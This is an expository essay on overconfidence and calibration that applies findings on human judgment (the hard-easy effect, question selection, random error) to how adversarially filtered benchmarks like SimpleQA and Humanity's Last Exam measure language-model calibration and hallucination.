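Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarizes his and Griffin's proposal that people attend to the strength of the evidence and neglect its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how credible the writer is. Confidence will be too high when the evidence is strong but has little weight, as when a stranger writes a glowing letter, and too low when the evidence is weak but has a lot of weight. On this view, difficulty produces overconfidence whether or not anyone picked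 the questions.

*Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) supported this with about 25 data sets that Juslin and two co-authors had compiled from studies using randomly sampled questions. Average confidence matched accuracy across the whole collection. But all five sets with an accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, by 7 points on average, and all four with an accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, by 5 points on average. The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts no gap between confidence and accuracy in any of the sets. Brenner and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced overconfidence except by making the questions easier.

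By 1998, there was enough data to look for such evidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of two-option general-knowledge questions, all answered on the half-range scale. They counted a set as representative only if the study reported that the researchers had defined a domain and sampled questions from it at random, and they counted all other sets as selected.

| | Selected sets | Representative sets |
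|---|---|---|
| All sets: number | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Confidence gap | 9 points | 1 point |
| Hard sets matched on accuracy: number | 29 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence gap | 10 points | 5 points |

Across all the sets, mean confidence was the same for both kinds and only accuracy differed. The ecological account predicts this, since a cue seems equally good however the researcher picked the question. A little selection would be enough to produce the difference. By the formula above, accuracy falls from 72% to 64% if researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to pick the questions that people get wrong as the ones they get right. But we'd also see equal confidence if people were insensitive to difficulty, so the upper half of the table can't settle the dispute.

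The lower half is more informative. Juslin and colleagues matched the representative sets that had an accuracy below 70% with selected sets that had the same accuracy. If only difficulty mattered, the gaps should have been equal, but the gap was twice as large in the selected sets (the 95% confidence interval was ±2 points around each figure).

These numbers imply that mean confidence was about 75% in the selected hard sets and 70% in the representative ones, which makes sense if a set can be hard in two ways. People may have only weak cues, so they should feel unsure, or they may have good cues that happen to point to the wrong answer, so they'll feel as confident as usual. Random sampling from a difficult domain mostly produces the first situation, and picking surprising questions produces the second.

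The comparison includes only 12 representative hard sets, and the studies differed in participants and topics as well as in how the researchers chose the questions. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports an experiment that avoids the second problem. A hundred students in Salzburg compared pairs of famous people, all drawn from a single list. In one set of questions they judged who was born earlier, and in the other who lived longer. Accuracy was 73.5% on births and only 57.1% on lifespans, but mean confidence also fell, from 76.8% to 62.3%, so overconfidence rose only from 3.3 to 5.2 percentage points. So people notice when a whole topic is hard, which counts against the claim that difficulty alone explains overconfidence.

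Selection can't explain the 5 points that remain in the representative hard sets. They may come from random error in people's confidence, which tends to push it above accuracy on hard questions; Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the hard-easy effect to statistical causes of this kind. A real bias could also contribute, such as the neglect of weight that Griffin and Tversky proposed, or the researchers may have sampled from a different domain than the one people had learned from. The matched comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and more than one may be right.

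Forecasts might offer a cleaner test, since nobody can pick questions for their surprising answers before the answers exist, but the results are mixed. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which people were less overconfident about upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, although the games were harder to get right. Brenner and colleagues cite overconfident forecasts by economists about recessions and by amateur bridge players about contracts. Selection therefore can't be the only source of overconfidence, at least outside general-knowledge tests.

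### Who defines the domain

A random sample represents only the domain that the researcher chose to sample, and another of Hoffrage's experiments shows how much this choice can matter. Sixty students in Salzburg judged which of two American cities was larger. For half of them, the cities came from the 75 largest in the United States (those above 200,000 inhabitants), and for the other half from the 32 largest (those above 400,000). In the two groups that got purely random pairs, the results were:

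| Domain | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 largest cities | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| 32 largest cities | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 points |

Moving the cutoff changed the gap by about as much as switching from general knowledge to cities did in 1991. These two groups had only ten students each, but the other four groups, for which Hoffrage controlled the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cities, showed the same pattern. Accuracy was lower for the 32 largest cities partly because they are closer in size, and partly because having heard of a city is a weaker clue to its size when nearly all the cities are well known. Confidence was higher, probably because the students recognized more of the names.

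Both sets of questions were random samples from clearly defined domains, so both were representative by the usual criterion. Yet the students looked slightly underconfident on one set and badly overconfident on the other. Hoffrage, who helped to create the theory, admits that he has no good way to say which domain is the natural one. He suggests that researchers could use small, complete domains, such as all African states, or interrupt people at random moments of the day and ask about their last decision.

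Unless the domain can be defined independently, the theory risks becoming unfalsifiable, because its defenders can explain any gap in a random sample by saying that people had learned from a different domain. Brenner and colleagues similarly complain that nobody knows how to define the population of questions that makes up a meaningful domain of knowledge. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to know whether people are overconfident in general, but less so for someone who only wants to know how far to trust an estimator on a particular kind of question, since that purpose defines the domain.

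### Whether people know how good their cues are

The theory also requires people to have learned the validities of their cues, which Gigerenzer and colleagues called a bold assumption. They based it on research suggesting that people register how often things occur without trying to, and they claimed only that the learned validities are about right on average across a group.

Hoffrage tested this more directly by asking the students how often a city they knew something about would be larger than one they had never heard of. Among the 75 largest cities, their average estimate was 70.5%, and the true figure was 87.5%. Among the 32 largest, their average estimate was 75.6%, and the true figure was 78.4%. So the cue was less accurate among the 32 largest cities, but the students thought it was more accurate there. They also underestimated its accuracy in both sets, whereas Griffin and Tversky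 would expect them to overestimate it.

A different experiment by Hoffrage found that German students were about as accurate about American cities (76.0%) as about German ones (75.7%), but less confident about the American ones (72.3% against 79.5%). The students knew much more about the German cities, and this seems to have raised their confidence without making them more accurate. Their confidence was 3.7 points below their accuracy for American cities and 3.8 points above it for German ones, so pooling the two sets would have shown almost perfect calibration.

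The clearest case of people overrating a cue comes from Brenner and colleagues, who gave 39 Stanford students a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and asked them to predict how people with that profile had answered 78 questions about their habits, preferences and choice of occupation. Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. Other students, who hadn't seen any profile, guessed how students in general would answer. Their guesses correlated better with the actual answers (0.61 and 0.75 for the two profiles used) than the predictions did (0.48 and 0.55). The predictors would have done better to ignore the profile and rely on what they knew about students in general.

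Half of the predictors judged a single person, and the other half estimated what percentage of people with the profile had given each answer. The two groups were equally overconfident, so asking about frequencies doesn't by itself remove overconfidence, contrary to what Gigerenzer had suggested. The experimenters wrote the questions instead of sampling them, and a defender of the ecological account could object to that. But they chose questions that covered a wide range of activities, and nothing suggests that they favored surprising ones.

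People's knowledge of their cues is thus patchier than the theory requires, but the effect of selection doesn't depend on cues. Juslin and colleagues accept that their review doesn't confirm the mechanism Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed. The formula for accuracy also works if *v* is the share of right answers among everything an estimator says with a given confidence, and *k* is how many times as likely the test's author was to pick a question the estimator gets wrong as one it gets right. An estimator that is perfectly calibrated across the domain will look overconfident on any test with *k* above 1, unless it can tell that the questions are unusually tricky and lowers its confidence to match.

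## How test questions for language models are selected

A test on which every model scores close to 100% can't show which model is better. Test builders therefore often try each question on existing models and keep it only if some of them get it wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. This raises *k*, the factor by which a test favors questions that an estimator gets wrong. The increase applies at least to the models used as filters, and probably to any model that makes similar mistakes. Researchers then often measure calibration on the remaining questions.

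### How questions enter a test

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that human annotators wrote each question and then looked at four answers to it from OpenAI models. They could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, one came from GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier. This filter is mild, since a question could pass even if three of the four answers were right.

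The filter for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was much stricter. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Questions with images were tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed and went on to human reviewers.

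Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset from 2017. The dataset may therefore favor surprising facts, but nobody removed the questions that a language model could answer.

Easy questions can be selected too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. One criterion for choosing them was "Shock Value", or how surprising it is when a leading model fails. The five best models were still right 96% to 98% of the time, so a high score doesn't show that a set is representative.

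### Reported calibration errors

Phan and colleagues asked each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They reported the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared distance of the bins from the diagonal. This error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) later added newer models in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

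| Model | Served as a filter | Accuracy on HLE | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 points |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 points |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% | 73 points |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% | 80 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (added later) | No | 21.6% | 72 points |
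| GPT-5 (added later) | No | 25.3% | 50 points |

The models used to filter the questions were bound to have an accuracy close to zero. They got a few questions right mainly because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. Their calibration error therefore mostly measures how high their confidence was. The grading prompt also recorded a confidence of 100% whenever a model gave none, which would raise the error further.

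Models that weren't used to filter the questions did almost as badly at launch. They may have made the same mistakes as the filter models, or the questions may have been hard. The difference matters because a rational model should be less confident when a question is hard.

Calibration errors have fallen since then but are still large. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two get 46.5% and 46.4% right, with calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The organizers also maintain a revised version of the exam, and in September 2026 they selected for difficulty again by replacing some of its easy questions with harder ones.

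Wei and colleagues published calibration plots for SimpleQA but no single figure for calibration error. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. When they instead measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer in 100 attempts, o1-preview's confidence was close to its accuracy.

### How filtering creates a gap

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. A test builder tries the same questions on a second model, which also gets 800 right, and keeps only the 200 it missed. The first model's confidence on these 200 is still 80%, but its accuracy depends on how many of them it also missed.

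| Errors of the two models | First model's right answers among the 200 | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 160 | 80% | 0 |
| Half of them shared | 100 | 50% | +30 points |
| Identical | 0 | 0% | +80 points |

In the middle row, the filter keeps half of the questions that the first model gets wrong and an eighth of those it gets right, so *k* is 4. The model is unchanged, but it now looks 30 points overconfident.

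Several filters can make the effect much larger. Suppose 86 of the 1,000 questions mislead every model, and each model also misses one in eight of the rest, independently of the others. One filter then produces the middle row of the table. The calibrated model's accuracy falls to 12.5% with two filters and to about 2% with three.

Filtering on this scale could account for GPT-5's whole gap between confidence and accuracy on HLE. Its accuracy was 25% and its calibration error 50 points, so its mean confidence was at most about 75%. Suppose GPT-5 would have answered 75% of all submitted questions correctly, and the filter kept 6% of the questions it would get right and 54% of those it would get wrong. The filter would then have kept 18% of all submissions, close to the actual 13,000 out of 70,000 (about 19%), and GPT-5 would have scored 25% on the questions that remained. Its HLE results are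 therefore consistent with GPT-5 being calibrated on the submissions, but they don't show that it was.

Filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the filter model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers can then remove some of the flawed questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, while Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of HLE's official answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of the exam, created partly to measure how much such flaws distort accuracy and calibration.

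### Whether a model should allow for the filter

A rational model with information about the filter should lower its confidence to the accuracy given by the earlier formula, which means dividing the odds of being right by *k*. With *k* = 4, a confidence of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 50%, 95% becomes 83%, and 60% becomes 27%. At this *k*, the model should switch answers on a two-option question if its initial confidence was below 80%.

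In practice, the model has to estimate *k*, and the HLE prompt doesn't mention the filter. Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognize their uncertainty given how badly they do on the exam, but at launch only the graders had those results. The models did have some clues. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and a model could infer that few people would know the answer. A model trained after January 2025 may also have seen text about the exam and recognize its questions. If so, its evidence warrants less confidence than the question alone would, and a model that remains 90% confident is overconfident in Dorst's sense.

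However, a model that lowers its confidence on everything that looks like an exam question would be underconfident when a biologist asks such a question because she wants to know about hummingbirds, since nobody has filtered the biologist's questions.

To test whether models make this adjustment, an experiment could give them the same filtered questions with and without an accurate description of the filter. It would also need to include unfiltered questions with an accurate description of how the researchers drew them. Otherwise, a model that becomes more cautious after any remark about the test would seem to be reasoning about selection.

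### Measures that count only failures

Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, which means stating false things as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object that either can occur without the other. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are all right.

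Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure hallucination more directly, by letting models decline to answer. Their test has 6,000 questions, which GPT-5 generated from authoritative sources, and they used models from many leading developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. The prompt tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. With *i* wrong answers, *p* partially correct ones and *a* questions declined,

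$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Right answers don't appear in this formula, so it gives the share of questions on which the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get fully right. As with the set of wrong answers discussed earlier, selecting questions by outcome can make a calibrated model look bad. Take two calibrated models that answer only when they are 90% confident and are 10% confident on every other question:

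| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 60 | 90 |
| Right | 54 | 81 |
| Wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 6/46 = 13% | 9/19 = 47% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 10% | 10% |

The two models are equally well calibrated and follow the same rule for when to answer. Model B's hallucination rate is more than three times as high only because it knows more and so declines fewer questions. In the extreme case, a model that answers everything and gets 99% right has a hallucination rate of 100%.

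The hallucination rate is easier to interpret when two models are equally accurate. At the test's launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. GPT-5 guessed more often, but that doesn't prove it was overconfident. It could have assigned its guesses a suitably low probability of being correct and still answered, since the prompt doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

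Jackson and colleagues rank models by a different score, the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Model B, the better-informed model, ranks higher, with a score of 72 to Model A's 48.

### What a representative set would be

Users' own questions are the obvious ones to test when deciding how far to trust a model, but it is hard to turn them into a test without further selection. *FactBench* (2024) started with prompts that real users had sent to language models, selected those whose answers could be checked with Google Search, and chose the final 1,000 partly by how often strong models got them wrong. The questions in such a set are realistic, but difficult ones are overrepresented.

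Test questions could also be drawn from the model's training distribution. Psychologists who defend the ecological account think people's confidence fits the environment they learned from, and a model's closest equivalent to that environment is its training data. But outsiders usually can't sample those data, and the model may have memorized the answers. Training also has several stages, and the questions used in the last stage may be very different from the text used in the first.

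A researcher can avoid these problems by defining a domain and sampling from it at random. Michael and colleagues did this with LifeEval, a set of questions about age at death. But the domain's boundaries are arbitrary, and Hoffrage's experiment with American cities showed that moving them can create a 12-point gap.

A test can cover the right topics without being a random sample of questions. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for 44% of US wages, then filtered the questions for difficulty. SimpleQA covers subjects from science to television, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its questions, and a third of its answers are dates. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers, duplicates and an imbalance of topics in SimpleQA, and cut it to 1,000 questions. They corrected these faults but also aimed to make the test more challenging,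 so their version is no closer to a random sample.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, comes close to measuring calibration on users' questions. Chhikara asked nine models for answers and stated confidence on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, a set based on questions that people had asked because they wanted information. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Model | SimpleQA | FaVIQ | TriviaQA |
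|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35%, 45 points | 56%, 32 points | 90%, 7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8%, 75 points | 47%, 43 points | 81%, 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 13%, 76 points | 45%, 46 points | 83%, 7 points |

Calibration was worst on the filtered set, but that set was also the hardest, so this comparison has the same problem as the early studies of people. One way to address this is to compare sets with similar accuracy, as Juslin and colleagues did. Gemma 2 9B was 36% accurate on FaVIQ, almost the same as GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and its ECE was 58 points, compared with 45 for GPT-4o. Because the models differ, this doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, but it shows that a model can be badly miscalibrated on questions that nobody wrote to make it fail.

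### What selection cannot excuse

FaVIQ is the clearest case, with an ECE of 32 points for GPT-4o. Some of the dataset's questions may be ambiguous or have outdated answers, and people may ask chatbots different questions, but these problems would have to be severe to explain an error that large.

Even on HLE, the filter can't easily explain the whole gap between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% and calibration error of 89 points imply that its mean confidence was between about 82% and 92%. Suppose it was 90%, both on the final questions and on the 13,000 that passed the filter, nearly all of which GPT-4o had missed. A calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, so it would have needed about 130,000 such answers to produce 13,000 errors, but contributors made only a little over 70,000 attempts. At 82% confidence, it would have needed about 72,000, or nearly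 every attempt. GPT-4o was therefore probably right less often than its confidence implied even across all the submissions, though these weren't representative, since contributors were trying to find questions that models would get wrong. Flaws in the answer key can't explain the whole gap either, because they would lower accuracy by about 15 points at most, even if the official answer was wrong every time the experts disagreed with it.

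Selection also can't easily explain why models with nearly the same accuracy on the same questions have very different calibration errors. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, two models with accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. If both were calibrated on unfiltered questions, the second would have to be far more accurate than the first on those questions but no more accurate on HLE.

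On SimpleQA, o1-preview's stated confidence was too high, while agreement between its repeated answers roughly matched its accuracy. Both measurements used the same questions, so the filter affected them equally. This suggests that the variation in the model's answers reflected uncertainty that its stated confidence didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because agreement might have been too low on unfiltered questions.

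## How random error produces over- and underconfidence

Drawing questions at random from a defined domain removes the effect of selection, but an unbiased estimator can still be miscalibrated. If its confidence contains random error, its most confident answers will be right less often than its confidence implies, and its least confident answers will be right more often. Random error can also produce a hard-easy effect, and under some conditions it pushes average confidence above accuracy.

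Psychologists noticed the problem because two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about people. One group studied how people revise their opinions, using problems with a known correct probability. For example, a bag is equally likely to hold 70% or 30% red chips. An experimenter draws a chip twelve times, putting it back each time, and gets eight reds. Bayes' theorem gives a 97% probability that the bag is mostly red. People's answers to such problems were generally too close to 50%, which looks like underconfidence. The other group ran calibration studies and generally found overconfidence.

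Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced the conflict between research on opinion revision and research on calibration to how each analyzed its data. Opinion revision researchers averaged the judgments for cases with the same correct probability, while calibration researchers grouped answers by reported confidence. When Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies, they could get overconfidence or underconfidence from the same data by changing the method. They explained this with a model in which a person reports a true judgment plus random error. In the simplest version, the true judgments are perfectly calibrated, which makes the person a noisy rational estimator.

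### Two ways to group the same answers

An invented example with three levels of confidence shows how the model works. The estimator answers 900 questions from a representative set. Its evidence warrants 60% confidence in 300 of the answers, 75% in another 300 and 90% in the last 300, and those are the shares it gets right. It reports the warranted confidence 60% of the time and each of the other two values 20% of the time. Each cell gives the number of answers, then the number right:

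| Warranted confidence | Reported 60% | Reported 75% | Reported 90% | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180, 108 right | 60, 36 right | 60, 36 right | 69% |
| 75% | 60, 45 right | 180, 135 right | 60, 45 right | 75% |
| 90% | 60, 54 right | 60, 54 right | 180, 162 right | 81% |
| Share right | 69% | 75% | 81% | |

A calibration plot uses the columns, which group answers by reported confidence. The estimator gets only 81% of its "90%" answers right because 120 of those 300 answers warranted less confidence and were reported as 90% by mistake. It gets 69% of its "60%" answers right because some of those answers warranted more confidence. The rows, which group answers by warranted confidence, instead make the estimator look underconfident about the answers it has most reason to be sure of. When the evidence warrants 90%, its mean report is only 81%.

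Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75% over all 900 answers, so there is no confidence gap. But the expected calibration error is 6 points, all due to noise.

The pattern in the columns is regression to the mean, and it occurs with almost any kind of random error. If the error is unrelated to the warranted confidence *r*, the best straight-line prediction of *r* from the reported confidence *c* is

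$$\hat r = \bar r + \lambda\,(c - \bar r), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{var}(r)}{\text{var}(r) + \text{var}(\text{error})}$$

If warranted confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% and the error has a standard deviation of 14 points, λ is about 0.51. Answers reported at 90% would be right roughly 83% of the time.

The upper limit on reports also contributes to the underconfidence in the rows. In the example, no report can exceed 90%, so errors on the 90% answers can only lower the report. If errors were equally likely in both directions at every level, they would cancel within each row, and only the columns would show a departure. But real confidence scales also have an upper limit, at most 100%, so researchers usually find both patterns.

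### A calibrated estimator with a hard-easy effect

Now suppose the estimator learns how noisy it is. It can't tell which of its "90%" answers are mistakes, but it knows that 81% of them will be right, so it reports 81% instead. Likewise it replaces 60% with 69%, and leaves 75% alone. It is now perfectly calibrated. If we again group the answers by the confidence that the original evidence warranted, which is also their accuracy, the mean reports are:

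| Accuracy on these questions | Mean report before the correction | Mean report after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% (+9 points) | 72.6% (+12.6 points) |
| 75% | 75% (0) | 75% (0) |
| 90% | 81% (−9 points) | 77.4% (−12.6 points) |

The correction put the estimator on the diagonal and made its hard-easy effect larger. It was still the right thing to do because it reduced the average squared distance between the reports and the warranted confidence by 30%, from 0.018 to 0.0126.

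The estimator looks overconfident on the 60% questions only to someone who knows which questions those are. An observer who sorts the questions by difficulty has information that the estimator lacked when it answered, so by Dorst's Deference condition, the observer should no longer adopt the estimator's rational confidence. Sorting by the estimator's own reports uses only information that the estimator had.

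Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in people, and suggest that language models would show similar biases if their confidence is also a noisy signal of accuracy. But the example shows that a hard-easy effect can appear both in an estimator that is miscalibrated because of its noise and in one that has fully corrected for the noise.

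### Noise in the evidence and noise in the report

These two estimators differ in where noise enters. Noise can affect the evidence, as when a person tries to read a sign through fog, or the report, as when a person has a settled opinion but is careless in turning it into a number. A rational estimator allows for noise in its evidence, so it stays calibrated. Noise in the report enters after the estimator has weighed its evidence, so it tilts the calibration curve unless someone adjusts the numbers.

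Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, simulated an ideal observer whose only source of error was noisy evidence. In the task, which is standard in vision research, some dots on a screen move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the observer judges the common direction. The task is harder when fewer dots move together, and their share changes from trial to trial. The observer knows how often each level of difficulty occurs, but not the level on any given trial.

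On the hardest trials, no dots move together, so accuracy is 50%. Chance fluctuations still make one direction look more likely, so the observer's confidence is above 50%. On the easiest trials, accuracy is close to 100%, but the observer can't rule out that the trial is a harder one that happened to look clear, so its confidence is lower than its accuracy. When Drugowitsch and colleagues grouped the trials by difficulty, they found overconfidence on hard trials and underconfidence on easy ones. When they pooled all the trials and grouped them by confidence, the observer was perfectly calibrated.

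This calibration depends on knowing the mix of difficulties. When the researchers made the observer assume the wrong mix, with either too many or too few extreme trials, the pooled curve also moved off the diagonal. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) describes a mild case in a model of monkeys' decisions about moving dots. The experiments used only a few strengths of motion, but the model allows for every strength in between, which makes it slightly underconfident. An estimator has the same problem when the questions on a test differ from those it is used to, for instance because of selection.

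Moore and Healy built a similar model for a person who has just taken a quiz and estimates their own score. Before the quiz, the person expects a score of *m*, with variance *v*. Taking the quiz gives them a gut feeling *y*, which equals their actual score plus a random error with mean zero and variance *v*ₑ. By Bayes' theorem, with normal distributions, their best estimate is then

$$E[\text{score} \mid y] = \alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\, y, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v_e}{v + v_e}$$

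(The article prints a larger weight α, which also counts the variance of individual luck and skill in the numerator. That would be the weight for estimating the quiz's average score, and it can't be right for one's own score, since it stays above zero even when the gut feeling is perfectly accurate.)

If people expect to score 5 out of 10 and α is one quarter, those who actually score 1 will estimate 2 on average, and those who score 9 will estimate 8. They discount a surprising impression of their score because part of the surprise is probably error. A researcher who knows the actual scores therefore sees estimates that are too close to the middle, even though nobody in the model is careless or vain.

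To test the model, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, and a payment rule rewarded them for reporting their beliefs honestly. Before taking a quiz, they expected to score 5.36 on average.

| Quizzes | Mean score | Mean estimate after the quiz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
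| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

The differences have the predicted signs, and they were larger among people who gave wider ranges for their score, as expected if uncertainty causes the pull toward the middle. People also didn't improve over the 18 rounds, although they got full feedback after each one. This could mean that their estimates were already about as good as their information allowed, but a bias that feedback doesn't correct would also explain it.

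The model predicts that people switch from overestimating to underestimating their scores at the prior expectation of 5.36, but a straight line fitted to the data puts the switch at about 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about their performance on easy quizzes, so their estimates of high scores regress less. The low scores on the hard quizzes may also have contributed, since someone who got 0 or 1 right has far more room to guess too high than too low.

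The experiment also found a kind of overconfidence that Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain. Ranges that people considered about 90% likely to contain a score contained it only 73% of the time. People did better after taking the quiz than before, but even then their own scores fell inside the ranges less often than they expected. So the same people whose average estimates were close to the rational pattern were too sure of how precise those estimates were.

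### When noise raises average confidence

In the three-level example, the errors cancel over the whole set only because it has as many answers at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Juslin and colleagues call the general problem a scale-end effect. On the half-range scale, which runs from 50% to 100%, noise can only raise the confidence of a person who is guessing and only lower that of a person who is rightly certain. It therefore raises mean confidence on hard sets and lowers it on easy ones, and the effect changes direction near 75% accuracy.

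Juslin and colleagues used almost 40,000 responses collected in their laboratory to estimate the variance of the random error at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. They calculated that with this much error and no bias, people should look 6 points overconfident on a set of questions where they get half the answers right and 6 points underconfident on a set where they get all of them right.

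The full-range scale makes noise harder to distinguish from bias. If a person's answers are consistently too extreme, fewer than 90% of their "90%" statements will be true, and more than 10% of their "10%" statements will be. Random error produces the same pattern. On the half-range scale, noise alone is easier to recognize because it makes low reports underconfident and high ones overconfident.

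Noise has a stronger effect if it enters before the estimator chooses its answer. Suppose two options are equally likely to be correct, and the estimator gives one 0.4 and the other 0.6. Each option is as likely to get the higher number as the lower one, so neither estimate is biased. But the estimator will pick the option with 0.6, so it will be 60% confident and right only 50% of the time. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

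The next table compares the two cases on two-option questions, using normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 14 points. When an error would push confidence below 50%, the estimator reports 50% if the noise comes after the choice, and switches to the other option if the noise comes before it.

| Warranted confidence in the better option | Confidence gap, noise after the choice | Confidence gap, noise before the choice |
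|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.6 points | +11.3 points |
| 70% | +0.4 points | +4.1 points |
| 90% | −2.0 points | −1.8 points |

When the better option has a 70% chance of being correct, noise before the choice raises mean confidence in the chosen answer to 70.9%. It also lowers accuracy to 66.9%, because the estimator sometimes picks the worse option. At 90%, the estimator hardly ever does this, and the upper end of the confidence scale matters more.

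More options give more chances for an estimate to be too high. If four options should each get 25% and the estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 35%, even after all four are adjusted equally to sum to 100%. This effect could inflate the confidence that Michael and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions, because that confidence is the highest of several estimates.

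An estimator's errors about each option may average to zero over many repetitions, but its errors about the option it chooses do not. An estimator that accounted for its noise would lower its estimate for the chosen option, and if every question were a coin toss, it would always report 50%. One that doesn't make this adjustment will have a positive confidence gap on hard questions, even with no tendency to favor high numbers.

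### Why accuracy and the gap move together

Part of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in accuracy changes the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency. For example, a person might take four equally difficult tests, with mean confidence and long-run accuracy both at 75%. By luck, they score 80% on two tests and 70% on the other two. They appear underconfident by 5 points on the first pair and overconfident by 5 points on the second, so a plot of the gap against accuracy shows a perfect hard-easy effect even though only luck differed between the tests.

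Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out how general this is. Let *d* be accuracy on a test and *f* mean confidence, and consider how *d* varies with the gap over many tests:

$$\text{cov}(d,\; f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d)$$

A hard-easy effect means this number is negative. It must be negative when mean confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. It is also negative if confidence is unrelated to the questions, since the first term is then zero. Merkle observes that a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes will therefore show a hard-easy effect.

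A perfectly calibrated person can also show the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greater on tests where accuracy is lower. Merkle considered tests drawn from one pool of questions, so that they differ in difficulty only by chance, and a person whose reports equal calibrated judgments plus random error. This person will show the effect if the variance of the error is smaller than the average of *t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the chance that an answer is right. This average measures how much luck there is in each answer. It is 0.167 if *t* is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and 0.145 if many answers are either guesses or certainties. Estimates of the error variance in people are between 0.015 and 0.03, well below both averages. With no error and *t* spread evenly, each extra point of accuracy would come with 0.89 points less overconfidence.

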